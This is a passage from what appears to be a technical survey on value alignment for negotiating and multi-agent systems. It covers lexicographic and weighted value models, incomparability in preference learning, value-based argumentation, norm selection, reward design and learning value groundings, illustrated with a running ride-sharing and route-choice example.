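The behaviour of the students who ignored some differences suggests a more realistic rule, in which a value decides the choice only if the options differ enough on it. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, learn both the ranked rewards and these thresholds from comparisons. They applied their method to about 2.45 million comparisons between US liver patients who could have received the same organ. Each patient had a score for need, based on expected survival without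 a transplant, and one for benefit, the days a transplant would add. The learned rule put need first, and no benefit could outweigh a gap in need of more than 65 days. A single reward fitted to the same data implies that about 104 extra days of benefit would outweigh a 65-day gap. The ranked rule matches US practice better, since organs are offered according to how sick patients are, and clinicians can then decline an offer that would do their patient little good.

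In a simulation of cancer treatment, the method predicted 92.4% of new comparisons correctly, against 89.1% for a single reward. The gain is modest, given that Hüyük and colleagues generated the data from their own model.

They also point out that thresholds can make preferences circular. Suppose a driver choosing among the three roads from the earlier example puts time first but ignores differences below 0.5. She prefers the highway to the city route, because the delay of 0.3 doesn't count and the highway uses less fuel. She prefers the slow country road, which scores −2.5 and −0.9, to the highway for the same reason. But she prefers the city route to the country road, because the delay of 0.7 is above her threshold. Another agent could keep leading her agent from one road to the next forever, with every swap looking like an improvement.

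Capping the scores avoids the problem. In the cancer simulation, the clinicians' first goal is an average white blood cell count of five, and anything above five counts as five. The size of the tumour matters only once they reach that goal. A driver choosing between the roads might likewise treat every time score better than −2.2 as −2.2. The city and the highway then tie on time, the highway scores better on fuel, and the country road comes last. This ranking, which is also Marta's, has no cycles because the cap applies to each road separately and not to the gap between two roads.

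### What a weight measures

Changing the units does not affect a strict order, because the order depends only on which score is higher. Weights do depend on the units, as the switch from hours to minutes showed. So if Marta answers on a questionnaire that time matters twice as much to her as fuel, her agent cannot use that answer yet. A better question is whether she would drive another 18 minutes to save the difference in fuel between the two roads. Her answer would compare two definite amounts, so it would mean the same in any units.

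One repair is to rescale each value from 0 to 1, with the ends of the scale fixed in advance, for instance at the fastest and slowest trips Marta has ever made. This is safer than setting the ends at the worst and best options on offer. If the options on offer set the scale, the city scores (1, 0) and the highway (0, 1), and a driver with weights of 3 and 2 takes the city. Adding the country road widens the ranges, so the highway's scores become 0.57 and 0.73 and its total is 3.17, while the city still has 3 and the country road gets 2. The driver switches to the highway because of a road she would never take. In a negotiation, the other side could exploit this by proposing a useless option.

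### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose a ride-sharing platform offers Marta three contracts, which her agent scores on privacy and affordability. The first keeps all her data private at full price and scores (1, 0). The second lets the platform track her everywhere at the lowest price and scores (0, 1). The third shares some of her data for a smaller discount and scores (0.4, 0.4).

The third contract is Pareto-efficient, because neither of the others scores at least as high on both values. But no choice of weights gives it the highest total. With weight *w* on privacy and 1 − *w* on affordability, the contracts total *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.4, and one of the first two totals is always at least 0.5. A driver who judged contracts by their worst-served value would choose the third, since each of the other two scores zero on one value.

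The problem is worse when the agent can't have its first choice. If *w* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the compromise ranks last. An agent with a weight of 0.55 on privacy would ask for full privacy and, if the platform refused, would accept full tracking before the compromise. That is an odd way to represent someone who cares almost equally about both values. A strict order that puts privacy first would at least rank the compromise second.

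The problem shrinks if agreements can be mixed. If Marta could alternate between the two extreme contracts, she would average (0.5, 0.5), which beats the compromise on both values. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that weights can find every Pareto-efficient result when the achievable results form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable. Even then, no weights single out the even split, because equal weights make it tie with both extremes. Some values also do not average. Six months of tracking would reveal where Marta lives and works just as well as a year would, so alternating contracts might give her far less than half the privacy. Many agreements also happen only once, so the parties cannot alternate.

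### When neither option is better

Every form so far assumes that a person can rank any two options or call them equal. Drago and colleagues drop this assumption. A person who sees two trajectories can answer that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable.

A small improvement to one option can distinguish the last two. If Marta thinks two contracts are equally good, a one-euro discount on either should decide the matter, but it won't help if she can't choose between her privacy and a large saving. Incomparability may come from a badly worded question or missing information, but Drago and colleagues are interested in cases where the values themselves conflict. Earlier methods usually discarded such answers as mistakes. Drago and colleagues cite experiments in which people postponed decisions more often when the options conflicted more, and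 one in which people who were free to defer chose more consistently than people who had to pick.

Their model gives each trajectory a separate utility for each of *d* objectives, where *d* is known in advance. The list δ contains the differences in utility between the first option and the second. Each of the four answers gets a score, and its probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula. The scores depend on the sum of the differences and on their spread *s*, the square root of the summed squared deviations from their mean. Three further parameters describe the person's tendency to call options equal (α), tendency to call them incomparable (β) and sensitivity to conflict (γ).

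For the highway against the city, δ is (−0.3, 0.8) if the two value scores serve as the utilities. The sum is 0.5 and the spread is 0.78. With α = 0.2, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Score | Highway against city | Same, with gaps ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway is better | half the sum | 27% | 20% |
| City is better | minus half the sum | 16% | 0% |
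| Equally good | α | 26% | 2% |
| Incomparable | γ*s* + β | 31% | 78% |

The person is more likely to decline when the conflict is bigger. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, gaps ten times as large would have made her almost certain that the highway was better. The new model reduces to the ordinary one when there is a single objective and both ties and incomparability are switched off.

Learning becomes harder, however. Fitting a model usually means minimising its negative log-likelihood, a measure of how badly it predicts the recorded answers. For the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, this measure is convex in the difference in utility, which means it is shaped like a bowl, and an algorithm that keeps going downhill reaches the bottom. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no reasonable model has this property. They call a model reasonable if its likeliest answer is a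 clear preference when one option is far better on everything, indifference when the options are equal, and incomparability when each is far better on something. Roughly, the proof works because incomparability has to be likely when the first option is far better on time and the second on fuel, and also when the reverse is true, but not at the midpoint, where the options are equal. The measure for an answer of "incomparable" would therefore have to be low on both sides and higher in the middle, which is impossible for a convex function.

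An algorithm may therefore get stuck in a solution that is not the best. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error, but part of the bound does not shrink with more data and is proportional to how often people answer "incomparable". For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the best solution by solving a finite number of convex problems. Finding an efficient procedure for three objectives is an open question.

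Even a perfect fit to a person's answers may not fully determine their utilities. If utilities are linear in known features and the comparisons are varied enough, as Drago and colleagues assume, the sum of the utilities is always identifiable. With two objectives, the rest is identifiable except for which objective is which and how large the conflict between them is. A person with large conflicts and low sensitivity gives the same answers as one with small conflicts and high sensitivity. Drago and colleagues therefore fix the sensitivity, γ, at a guess that is no lower than the true value. But if the guess is 2.5 times too high, the learned differences between highway and city are (0.03, 0.47) instead of (−0.3, 0.8), so the highway appears better on both objectives when it is actually worse on one. With two objectives, the policies computed from the learned utilities are still Pareto-efficient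 for the person's true utilities, though they may cover only some of the possible trade-offs.

With three objectives, much more information is lost, because the model depends only on the sum and the spread, and infinitely many rotations of the utilities leave both unchanged. For example, the differences (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1) both have a sum of 3 and a spread of 2.45, so they give identical probabilities for all four answers. No number of such comparisons could distinguish the first case, where one option is at least as good on every value, from the second, where each option is better on at least one value. Beyond three objectives the guarantees become vacuous, and Drago and colleagues conjecture that four possible answers can never identify many objectives well.

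This is less of a problem for value system learning if judges have already compared options on each named value, as in value grounding learning. The learner then knows which score measures efficiency and which measures privacy, and needs the four answers only to work out how a person combines the scores.

Declining to trade values off also changes how much an agent has to measure. In *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) take the person's preference order as known and ask how many noisy measurements it takes to find the best options. Suppose one option beats another by the same margin on all ten values, and the agent can measure one value at a time. Under a strict lexicographic order, it only has to measure the first value. If it has to establish that the option wins on all ten, it needs ten times as many measurements. But if each option wins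 on five values and every measurement covers all ten, establishing that neither dominates takes only a fifth as many measurements as finding the lexicographic winner.

An agent that learns that two of Marta's values cannot be compared still has to respond to offers that involve both. Going back to ask her seems more sensible than accepting any option that no other beats on every value, which would leave a large choice to chance.

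### Weights that change with the situation

Some choices look inconsistent only because the context has changed. *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, 2025) proposes weights that depend on features of the context, such as whether a trip is for business or leisure. The grounding stays the same for everyone in every context. If Marta gives time three times the weight of fuel on business trips and twice the weight otherwise, she takes the city route to meetings and the highway on holiday. No fixed ratio of weights could strictly favour both choices.

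The model may find a new value system for every circumstance. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues observe that if the time of day is one of the features, the weights might differ between 9:00 and 9:01. In the extreme case, a model that gives each of Marta's trips its own ratio, such as 3 to 1 for a trip through the city and 2 to 1 for a trip on the highway, fits any record of her driving perfectly but predicts nothing about tomorrow. The researchers recommend limiting the number of contexts that can change the weights and, where possible, keeping the link between context and weights interpretable, for instance through clusters or explicit rules. They had not yet implemented the architecture, so it is unknown how many contexts real drivers need.

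Even with a small number of contexts, a model can misrepresent a person's values. On the day Marta collects her prescription in the centre, a model with a context called "errand" could fit her choice by raising the weight on time, although she is in no greater hurry than usual. If her agent then negotiated a departure time for the errand, it would concede too much for speed. The model should include the pharmacy in the trip's purpose and leave her values unchanged.

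More expressive forms generally share this difficulty. They fit choices that plain weights cannot, but the more a model can fit, the less one can learn about the person from any single choice. The model also becomes harder for the person to check. With weights of 2 and 1 and efficiency in hours, Marta's agent can tell her that it will spend half an hour to save one unit of fuel, and she can object. If her weights differ between two contexts, she has two such statements to check. An agent with a cap can tell her just as simply that any trip up to 2.2 hours is fine and that it will save fuel within that limit. But if the weights change by the minute, or the model has three learned utilities that can be rotated without changing its predictions, she has no such statement to check.

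Plain weights in stated units are therefore a sensible place to start, with something richer only where they are shown to fail, as they do for a principal who wants the middle contract or who will not trade away privacy for anything. Often a well-chosen question can reveal the failure. Marta's weights and the cap of 2.2 hours rank the three roads identically, but they rank a fourth road differently if it takes 2.3 hours and scores −0.5 on fuel. Her weights give it −5.1, the best score of the four, while the cap puts it behind both the highway and the city. Her agent can find out which ranking fits her by asking which road she would take.

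## Value rules written by hand

A designer can write values into a multi-agent system directly instead of questioning or observing people. Someone then has to decide which values to label, what each label means, how the values rank and which norms apply. The established methods leave some of these decisions to a person and calculate the rest.

### Disputes between values

People can accept each other's arguments and still disagree. One person may want a higher income tax because it promotes equality, and another may oppose it because enterprise deserves a reward. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, traces such disagreements to how people rank the values behind the arguments.

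A value-based argumentation framework contains a set of arguments, a list of which arguments attack which, and a label on each argument for the value it promotes. The designer supplies all of this, and the audience, which may be one person or a group, supplies only a strict ranking of the values. An attack defeats its target unless the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. To find what the audience should accept, a program accepts every argument that no other argument defeats, discards the arguments that these defeat, and repeats this on the rest. This gives exactly one answer as long as no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments for the same value.

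In Bench-Capon's main example, a diabetic called Hal loses his insulin in an accident, enters Carla's house while she is out, and uses some of hers. Does he have to compensate her? Four arguments form a circle:

| Argument | Value | Attacks | Life first | Property first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity: people may use others' property to save their own lives | Life | Theft | Accept | Reject |
| Compensation: anyone who uses another's property must pay for it | Property | Necessity | Reject | Accept |
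| Poverty: nobody should die for being too poor to pay | Life | Compensation | Accept | Reject |
| Theft: not even starvation excuses stealing | Property | Poverty | Reject | Accept |

If life ranks above property, the compensation argument cannot defeat the necessity argument, and the theft argument cannot defeat the poverty argument. Both life arguments therefore stand, and the poverty argument defeats the compensation argument, so Hal owes nothing. If property ranks above life, the two property arguments stand for the same reason, and Hal has to pay.

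But Carla is also diabetic, which adds two more arguments about life. The first is that Hal put Carla's life at risk. It attacks the necessity argument, and the compensation argument attacks it because replacing the insulin would remove the risk. The second is that nobody may save their own life by endangering someone else's. It attacks the poverty argument, and the necessity argument attacks it.

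Hal has to replace the insulin whichever value comes first. If property comes first, compensation stands as before. If life comes first, compensation can no longer defeat the argument about the risk to Carla, so that argument stands and defeats necessity. Nothing then defeats the argument against endangering others, so it defeats poverty. That removes the only attacker of compensation, which therefore stands.

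Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it is accepted under every ranking of values, and subjectively acceptable if it is accepted under only some. A negotiating agent can use objectively acceptable arguments without knowing how the other side ranks its values.

The framework has no counterpart to a grounding. Compensation promotes property because the designer attached that label, and the framework includes no way to show that the label is wrong. The ranking is also strict, so no number of arguments about property can defeat one about life. It therefore cannot represent Marta's ratio of 2 to 1.

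### Working back from arguments to values

Running the procedure in reverse shows which rankings would make a person accept a given argument. In the four-argument dispute, anyone who thinks that Hal owes nothing must rank life first. In the larger dispute, every ranking leads a person to accept compensation, so accepting it reveals nothing about their values. Arguments that people accept whatever their ranking are therefore the safest to use in a negotiation, but they are useless for learning someone's values.

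Sometimes knowing that a person accepts one argument is enough to work out their complete ranking of values. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, describe a debate about a city development project, with two arguments each about sustainability, economics and traffic. Suppose a resident accepts a sustainability argument whose only attacker is the other sustainability argument. No ranking can block an attack between arguments for the same value, so an economic argument has to defeat the attacker, which requires economics to rank above sustainability. But the other economic argument attacks the first, and only a traffic argument can defeat it, so traffic must rank above economics. The only one of the six possible rankings that fits is traffic first, economics second and sustainability third.

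In general, this search is hard. Deciding whether at least one ranking leads to an argument being accepted is NP-complete, and deciding whether every ranking does is co-NP-complete. Dunne and Bench-Capon note in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* that efficient methods exist for the corresponding questions about a single known audience. The difficulty comes from the number of rankings, which is 3.6 million for ten values. Kim and colleagues already consider that impractical, though trying every ranking still works for short lists of values.

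They also found an easy case that resembles a two-party negotiation. If the arguments fall into two camps that attack only each other, and no value has more than two arguments, a fast algorithm can answer both questions. Relaxing either condition alone makes the problem hard, even if the limit rises only to three arguments per value. For the hard cases, Dunne's *Propositional Encodings of Value-based Argumentation Questions* translates the search into a logical formula that existing satisfiability solvers can process.

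An observer learns more if people also report which attacks they regard as successful. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019) proves that such reports always determine a single strict ranking if and only if, for every two values, some argument for one attacks some argument for the other. If a debate contains no attack in either direction between arguments about privacy and arguments about fuel, it may not reveal how Marta ranks the two.

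*Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues, 2017) examines whether differences in values could explain why members of a group report different attacks between arguments. In its example, a city council considers a ban on diesel cars like the one that affects Piet. One argument against the ban is that artisans cannot afford new vehicles. A councillor who ranks the environment above social fairness may leave this attack out of her report, while a colleague with the opposite ranking includes it. The task is to find one underlying set of attacks, one assignment of values to arguments, and a ranking for each person that together reproduce all the reports. In many cases an algorithm can check efficiently whether a solution exists, even if nobody has said which value each argument promotes. A solution would not prove that values caused the disagreement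 because, as Airiau and colleagues acknowledge, people may instead interpret the arguments differently.

### Choosing norms for a society

A platform operator who knows how its users rank their values can choose norms accordingly. In *Value-aligned norm selection*, Serramia Amoros (2021) observes that lawmakers rarely consider moral values explicitly, even when they have ethics in mind. The thesis develops quantitative and qualitative methods for choosing the norms that best align with a society's values.

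A ride-sharing platform might consider three norms. The first requires drivers to share their live location, which supports safety. The second bans the collection of location data, which supports privacy. The third requires passengers to split the costs equally, which supports fairness. The first two conflict, so the platform can adopt only one of them. It should adopt the first if its users rank safety above privacy, and the second if they rank privacy higher. It should adopt the third in either case.

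The weak point is the link between norms and values. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, point out that earlier work by Serramia and others on choosing norms takes as given how far each norm supports each value. If location sharing were entered as supporting safety but distracted drivers and caused accidents, it would still count in favour of safety until someone corrected the entry.

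Sierra and colleagues calculate the link from consequences instead. They model the world as a set of states with actions that lead from one to another, and a norm changes where some actions lead. For each person and value, a function gives every step from one state to the next a number between −1 and 1, which says how much the person prefers the new state. The alignment of a norm with the value is then

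(sum of these numbers over every step of every path) / (total number of steps),

where the paths are those possible under the norm. A positive result means that the norm tends to lead to states the person prefers. Since there may be too many paths to list, a program can estimate the average from a random sample.

They test this on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The norms are taxes on each round's winnings. A rising tax takes nothing from winnings of 0 or 3, takes 3 from 6, and takes 5 from 9. A flat tax takes a third of everything. The last two rows of the table follow ten rounds in which the first player always cooperates and the second does so in five:

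| | No tax | Rising tax | Flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| Only the second defects | 0 and 9 | 0 and 4 | 0 and 6 |
| Both defect | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| After ten rounds | 30 and 75 | 15 and 35 | 20 and 50 |
| Gap, relative to the richer player | 60% | 57% | 60% |

If equality means a small relative gap between the players, the rising tax promotes it better than the flat tax or no tax. The flat tax does no better than no tax because it takes the same share from both players. Sierra and colleagues obtained this ranking from 20,000 simulated games whenever one player always made the same move and the other chose at random. When both chose at random, none of the three options did better than another.

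They also tried three other definitions of preferences about "equality". Under the most selfish one, a person prefers to gain more, whatever the effect on equality. For a player who always cooperates, this reverses the result, with no tax first and the rising tax last. The other two definitions combine equality with personal gain, and they usually rank all three norms equally. The designer's definition of the label can therefore determine which norm ranks first, even when a program calculates each norm's alignment.

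The winning norm is also less attractive than its score suggests. In the ten rounds above, the rising tax halves the first player's income but reduces the gap by only three percentage points. The tax also makes mutual cooperation worth no more than mutual defection, so real players would have less reason to cooperate. This effect does not appear when moves are chosen at random.

The formula can also miss unfairness along the way, as when Marta drives for fifty days before Piet takes a turn. If each step's number is the reduction in the gap, the numbers along a path add up to the initial gap minus the final one, and everything in between cancels out. Sierra and colleagues suggest that a later version could also account for how much the preferences fluctuate.

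Montes and Sierra (2020) extend the model with ideas from game theory. They define value-based versions of Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and of Pareto optimality. Their 2022 paper, *Synthesis and properties of optimally value-aligned normative systems*, moves from scoring norms to constructing them.

### Rewards that produce a given ranking

If the agents learn by trial and error, a designer can build the values into their rewards. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues present an algorithm for this in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026). They described an earlier version in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (2023).

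In the 2023 version, the designer supplies a strict ranking of the values and a separate reward for each, positive for praiseworthy actions and negative for blameworthy ones. The agent's own task counts as one more value, called achievement, which may not come first in the ranking because the end does not justify the means. A policy is ethical if it is best in the lexicographic order given by this ranking. Ordinary learning algorithms maximise a single reward, so the problem is to find positive weights for which every policy that maximises the weighted sum of the rewards is also ethical.

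The paper proves that, in any finite environment, some set of weights reproduces the choices of a person who ranks values strictly, but those weights depend on the available policies. For example, suppose a driver puts sustainability strictly above efficiency, and efficiency has a weight of 1. If she can choose only between the city and the highway, any weight above 0.375 on sustainability makes the highway optimal. If the country road is also available, she should take it because it beats the highway by 0.3 on sustainability. The highway is 0.4 better on efficiency, so the weight on sustainability now has to be above 1.33. For longer rankings, the proof combines the lower values into one weighted reward and repeats the argument with the next value up.

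The algorithm first computes the convex hull, which here is the set of policies that are best for some positive weights. It then picks the ethical policy from this set and uses linear programming to find the smallest weights for which this policy scores higher than the others. The weights should be small because the researchers assume that rewards cost the designer something.

They tried this on a simulated car that has to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps. Safety ranked first, then comfort, then achievement. A car optimized only for its own task would average 10 on achievement, −20 on comfort and −7.5 on safety, whereas the ethical policy scores 6, 0 and 0. The algorithm returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, and a standard learning algorithm then converged to the ethical policy.

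Safety ranks first but has the smallest weight. That weight is enough to keep safety first in this environment because each violation deducts 10 points, while the selfish policy gains only 4 points of achievement. Reading the weights as degrees of importance would wrongly suggest that arriving is the car's top priority.

The guarantee covers only the best policy. In another example from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, an agent has four possible actions. The scores below run from the most important value to the least, and the actions are in the correct lexicographic order:

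| Action | Scores | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8, 4, 3 | 15 |
| Second | 8, 1, −2 | 7 |
| Third | 2, 5, 3 | 10 |
| Fourth | −1, 5, 4 | 8 |

Equal weights still rank the best action first, but they rank the second-best action last. This error would matter for a negotiating agent whose first proposal fails, though not for a car that can always follow its best policy.

The time needed to compute the convex hull grows steeply with the number of values. In a series of test environments, the algorithm took about 6 seconds with four values, 49 seconds with five, 12 minutes with six and nearly five hours with seven. Computing the hull took almost all of this time. The hull does not depend on the ranking, so the algorithm can reuse it and process a new ranking in a fraction of a second. A platform could therefore apply a different ranking for every principal, provided that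 someone supplied the rankings.

Rodríguez Soto, López Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2023) extend the approach to environments where several agents learn at once, and prove that, under certain conditions, the agents' joint behaviour is ethical. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, propose using such learning both to design an organisation's protocols and to train its members to respect its values.

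### Fixed and learned values compared

The methods divide the work between people and algorithms in different ways:

| Method | Labels | Meanings | Ranking or weights | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based argumentation | Designer | Designer labels each argument | Each audience | Not part of the model |
| Norm selection | Decision maker | Ratings of how far norms support values | The society's ranking, taken as given | Algorithm chooses from a list |
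| Outcome-based alignment | Designer | Designer's formulas over states | Designer's rule for combining values | Algorithm scores a list |
| Reward design | Designer | Designer's reward functions | Given ranking, which the algorithm turns into weights | Not a separate part |
| Value system learning | Designer | Judges' comparisons | Each person's behaviour | Designer |

The main attraction of fixed values is that they allow guarantees. If the rewards and the model of the environment are right, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues can prove that an agent with an optimal policy respects the ranking. No comparable proof is possible for weights that an algorithm estimated from Marta's trips, because the estimate may be wrong. But the proof takes the written values as given, so it cannot establish that people hold them. The theorem would still be true if the designer of the car forgot to penalise driving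 too close to cyclists, even though an optimal policy might then pass within centimetres of them.

Fixed values are also usually easier to inspect. A person can read "privacy before price" and object to it, and an auditor can find the exact attack that failed in a dispute. Plain learned weights are readable too, but a learned grounding may be harder to check, especially if it is a neural network that outputs scores without reasons.

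A written rule also doesn't copy a person's bad behaviour, as long as that behaviour didn't influence the rule. Suppose a landlord has always turned away tenants of a certain nationality. An algorithm that learned from the landlord's past decisions could treat this as a preference and negotiate accordingly.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that hand-made specifications of values are prone to error. For example, two communities used uHelp, and a designer who met only the single mothers would have written the wrong definition of fairness for the older people. Judges from both communities could have revealed the difference by comparing examples. Learned definitions can also be wrong, but people can correct them without writing a formula.

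A fixed ranking may also not suit everyone, since people rank values differently. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) criticise research on value-aligned norms for considering one value at a time and ignoring differences between agents. This objection is strongest against norms, because they apply to everyone. Value-based argumentation allows a ranking for each audience, and reward design can switch rankings with little extra effort. These methods lack a way to find out each person's ranking, which value system learning tries to provide.

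Context causes similar problems. A rule that puts privacy above safety may suit Marta on an ordinary trip but not after an accident, when the ambulance needs her location. The designer can write an exception for accidents, but only after thinking of them. A learning algorithm doesn't need the exception written in advance, but it needs examples from similar situations and a description of the context that distinguishes them. If Marta has never had an accident, her past behaviour contains no such examples, so the written exception is better.

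The designer still determines much of a learned value system. In the framework of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, the designer chooses the labels, and assumption A2 fixes the linear form before any data arrive. The designer also decides what the states include. If they include travel time and fuel but not the cameras on the highway, the algorithm couldn't learn what privacy means there from any set of comparisons. Norms have to be in the transition function, or the algorithm may treat obedience as preference, as it did with Piet and the diesel ban.

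### Fixed limits with learned weights

A system can use both approaches, since each covers a weakness of the other. Fixed norms remove the options that no principal may choose, and learned weights rank the rest. The landlord's agent could learn how much rent its principal would give up for a longer lease, while a norm stopped it from considering a tenant's nationality.

The order of the two steps matters because a norm that removes options works whatever the other scores are. If the designer instead added lawfulness as another heavily weighted value, a large enough gain on other values could outweigh it. The method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues finds a large enough weight for a known environment, but a new option can make that weight too small, as the country road did.

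Norms can also limit the damage from errors in learning. If the city bans any trip that scores below −1.9 on sustainability, Marta gets the highway even when her agent overestimates her ratio as 3 to 1. But the ban also applies to Piet, and lowers his best total from −9.2 to −9.6. It therefore needs a justification that applies to him too, such as the health of people who live in the centre.

The ban also makes it harder to learn from behaviour. Marta and Piet now both choose the highway over the country road, which shows only that each gives efficiency more than 0.75 times the weight of sustainability. Before the ban, their different choices between the city and the highway distinguished them, but an algorithm given only trips made under the ban could not tell them apart. Designers who want to learn people's weights should therefore ask them for comparisons that include forbidden options,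 instead of relying on the choices they make.

Learning can also come first and produce a fixed rule. *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns how clinicians implicitly define bioethical values. It uses these definitions to compare the possible actions for a patient, then builds a protocol that recommends the actions most aligned with all the values. Clinicians can read the protocol and dispute a recommendation before anyone applies it, though the recommendations are only as good as the learned definitions.

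## Learning what a value means in a given setting

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons between options for value grounding learning, the first of the two tasks in their framework. An algorithm could also try to learn what sustainability means on the road by finding a reward that explains the trips of a driver who cares only about sustainability. They use comparisons because such a driver's trips show only which option is best.

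### Why the best choice reveals too little

A minimal example has one state and three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*. An observer sees someone choose *a* every time. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 explain this behaviour, but so do rewards of 3, 1 and 2, so the observer can't tell whether the person prefers *b* or *c*.

The same happens on the three roads. A driver who wants only to save fuel always takes the country road. An algorithm that saw only these trips could conclude that the city route is greener than the highway. This mistake would be harmless if everyone took the country road, but Marta and Piet are negotiating about the other two.

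Marta's choice depends on how much greener one road is than another. A ranking of all three roads would give only their order, so the judge also has to indicate the size of the differences.

### When two groundings are equivalent

The learned scores don't have to match the original ones exactly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call two groundings *G* and *Ĝ* equivalent over a set of trajectories if, for every linear aggregation function *f* and every two trajectories τ and τ′ in the set,

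*f*(*G*(τ)) ≥ *f*(*G*(τ′)) exactly when *f*(*Ĝ*(τ)) ≥ *f*(*Ĝ*(τ′)).

The equivalence of value system functions concerned one person's ranking, but this condition has to hold for all possible weights, so that a platform can learn the grounding before it knows whom it will serve. Suppose a learned grounding gives the highway −1.3 on sustainability instead of −1.2. Marta's total for the highway becomes −5.5, which still beats −5.6 for the city. But a driver who weights time 2.5 to 1 would switch from the highway to the city, so the two groundings are not equivalent.

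### Learning from graded comparisons

Each training example for a value *v* is a triple (τ, τ′, *y*), where *y* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much better τ promotes the value than τ′ does. *y* is calculated from the true alignment scores *A*ᵥ(τ) and *A*ᵥ(τ′) with the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, comparing the highway with the city on sustainability gives *y* = 0.69.

A neural network with adjustable parameters θ assigns a reward to each step, based on observable features such as the length of a road segment. Adding these rewards gives the learned score *R̂*(τ) of a whole trajectory. The same formula, with *R̂* in place of *A*ᵥ, then gives the network's own prediction *p* for each comparison. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over the dataset *D*:

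*L*(θ) = −(1/|*D*|) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

Each comparison contributes least to the loss when *p* equals *y*. Suppose an untrained network scores both roads at −1.5, so that *p* is 0.5. The slope of the loss is *p* − *y* = −0.19 for the highway's score and +0.19 for the city's, so the highway's score should rise and the city's should fall. If the program could adjust the two scores directly, with a step size of 1, training would go like this:

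| Updates | Highway | City | Gap | *p* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.50 | −1.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 1 | −1.31 | −1.69 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.639 |
| 2 | −1.21 | −1.79 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.625 |
| Many | −1.10 | −1.90 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.619 |

The loss never reaches zero, because *y* lies between 0 and 1. Too large a gap also raises the loss, which would be 0.98 at a gap of 3. If the judge had said only that the highway is greener, *y* would be 1. Every increase in the gap would then lower the loss, so nothing in this comparison would limit the gap.

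The actual algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, which affect many trajectories at once. It draws a batch of comparisons, calculates *p* for each, changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for a set number of steps. It then does the same for the next value. The pseudocode in the accepted manuscript by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues omits the minus sign of the loss, so an implementation that followed it literally would push the scores in the wrong direction.

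The judge grades whole trajectories, but the network has to learn rewards for single steps. In the earlier breakdown, the city route scores −0.4 on the approach road and −1.6 in the centre. A single grade for the whole route can't show that the centre is the wasteful part. The network can learn this only from other trips that include one of the two segments or similar ones.

### What the method guarantees

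Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove three propositions about this method. Proposition 1 assumes that the grades come from a true reward *R* that the network is able to represent, that training reaches the minimum of the loss, and that a chain of comparisons links any two trajectories in the dataset. Then

*R̂*(τ) = *R*(τ) + *C*

for every trajectory in the dataset, with the same constant *C*. In the worked example *C* is 0.1, since training ended at −1.10 and −1.90 instead of −1.20 and −2.00.

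The proof starts at the minimum, where *p* equals *y* for every pair. The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so the learned differences are correct, and the learned scores of the two trajectories in a comparison must be off by the same amount. Each comparison in the chain shares a trajectory with the next, so the error is the same for every trajectory in the chain.

The learned ranking can be wrong if the comparisons don't connect all the options. Suppose the judge compares the highway with the city, and the country road with the ring road, but never compares a road from one pair with a road from the other. The ring road scores −1.2 on sustainability. A network could score the country road at −1.9 and the ring road at −2.2 and still reproduce both of the judge's grades perfectly, but it would rank the country road below the highway. One comparison between the country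 road and the highway would correct the mistake.

The proposition applies only to trajectories in the dataset. For instance, if every training trajectory has 50 steps, an error that adds 0.1 to the reward for each step raises every total by 5 and leaves all comparisons between them unchanged. Among new trajectories of different lengths, the same error would favour the longer ones.

Proposition 2 says which errors don't matter. Let **R**(τ) be the list of true scores for all values and **R̂**(τ) the list of learned ones. The two groundings are equivalent if

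**R**(τ) = *b* **R̂**(τ) + **K**

for every trajectory, where *b* is a positive number and **K** contains one constant per value. Whatever a person's weights are, the constants add the same amount to every trajectory's total, and multiplying all totals by *b* leaves their order unchanged. If the learned scores were 5 too high on efficiency and 3 too high on sustainability, Marta's totals would be 7.4 for the city and 7.6 for the highway, and she would still take the highway.

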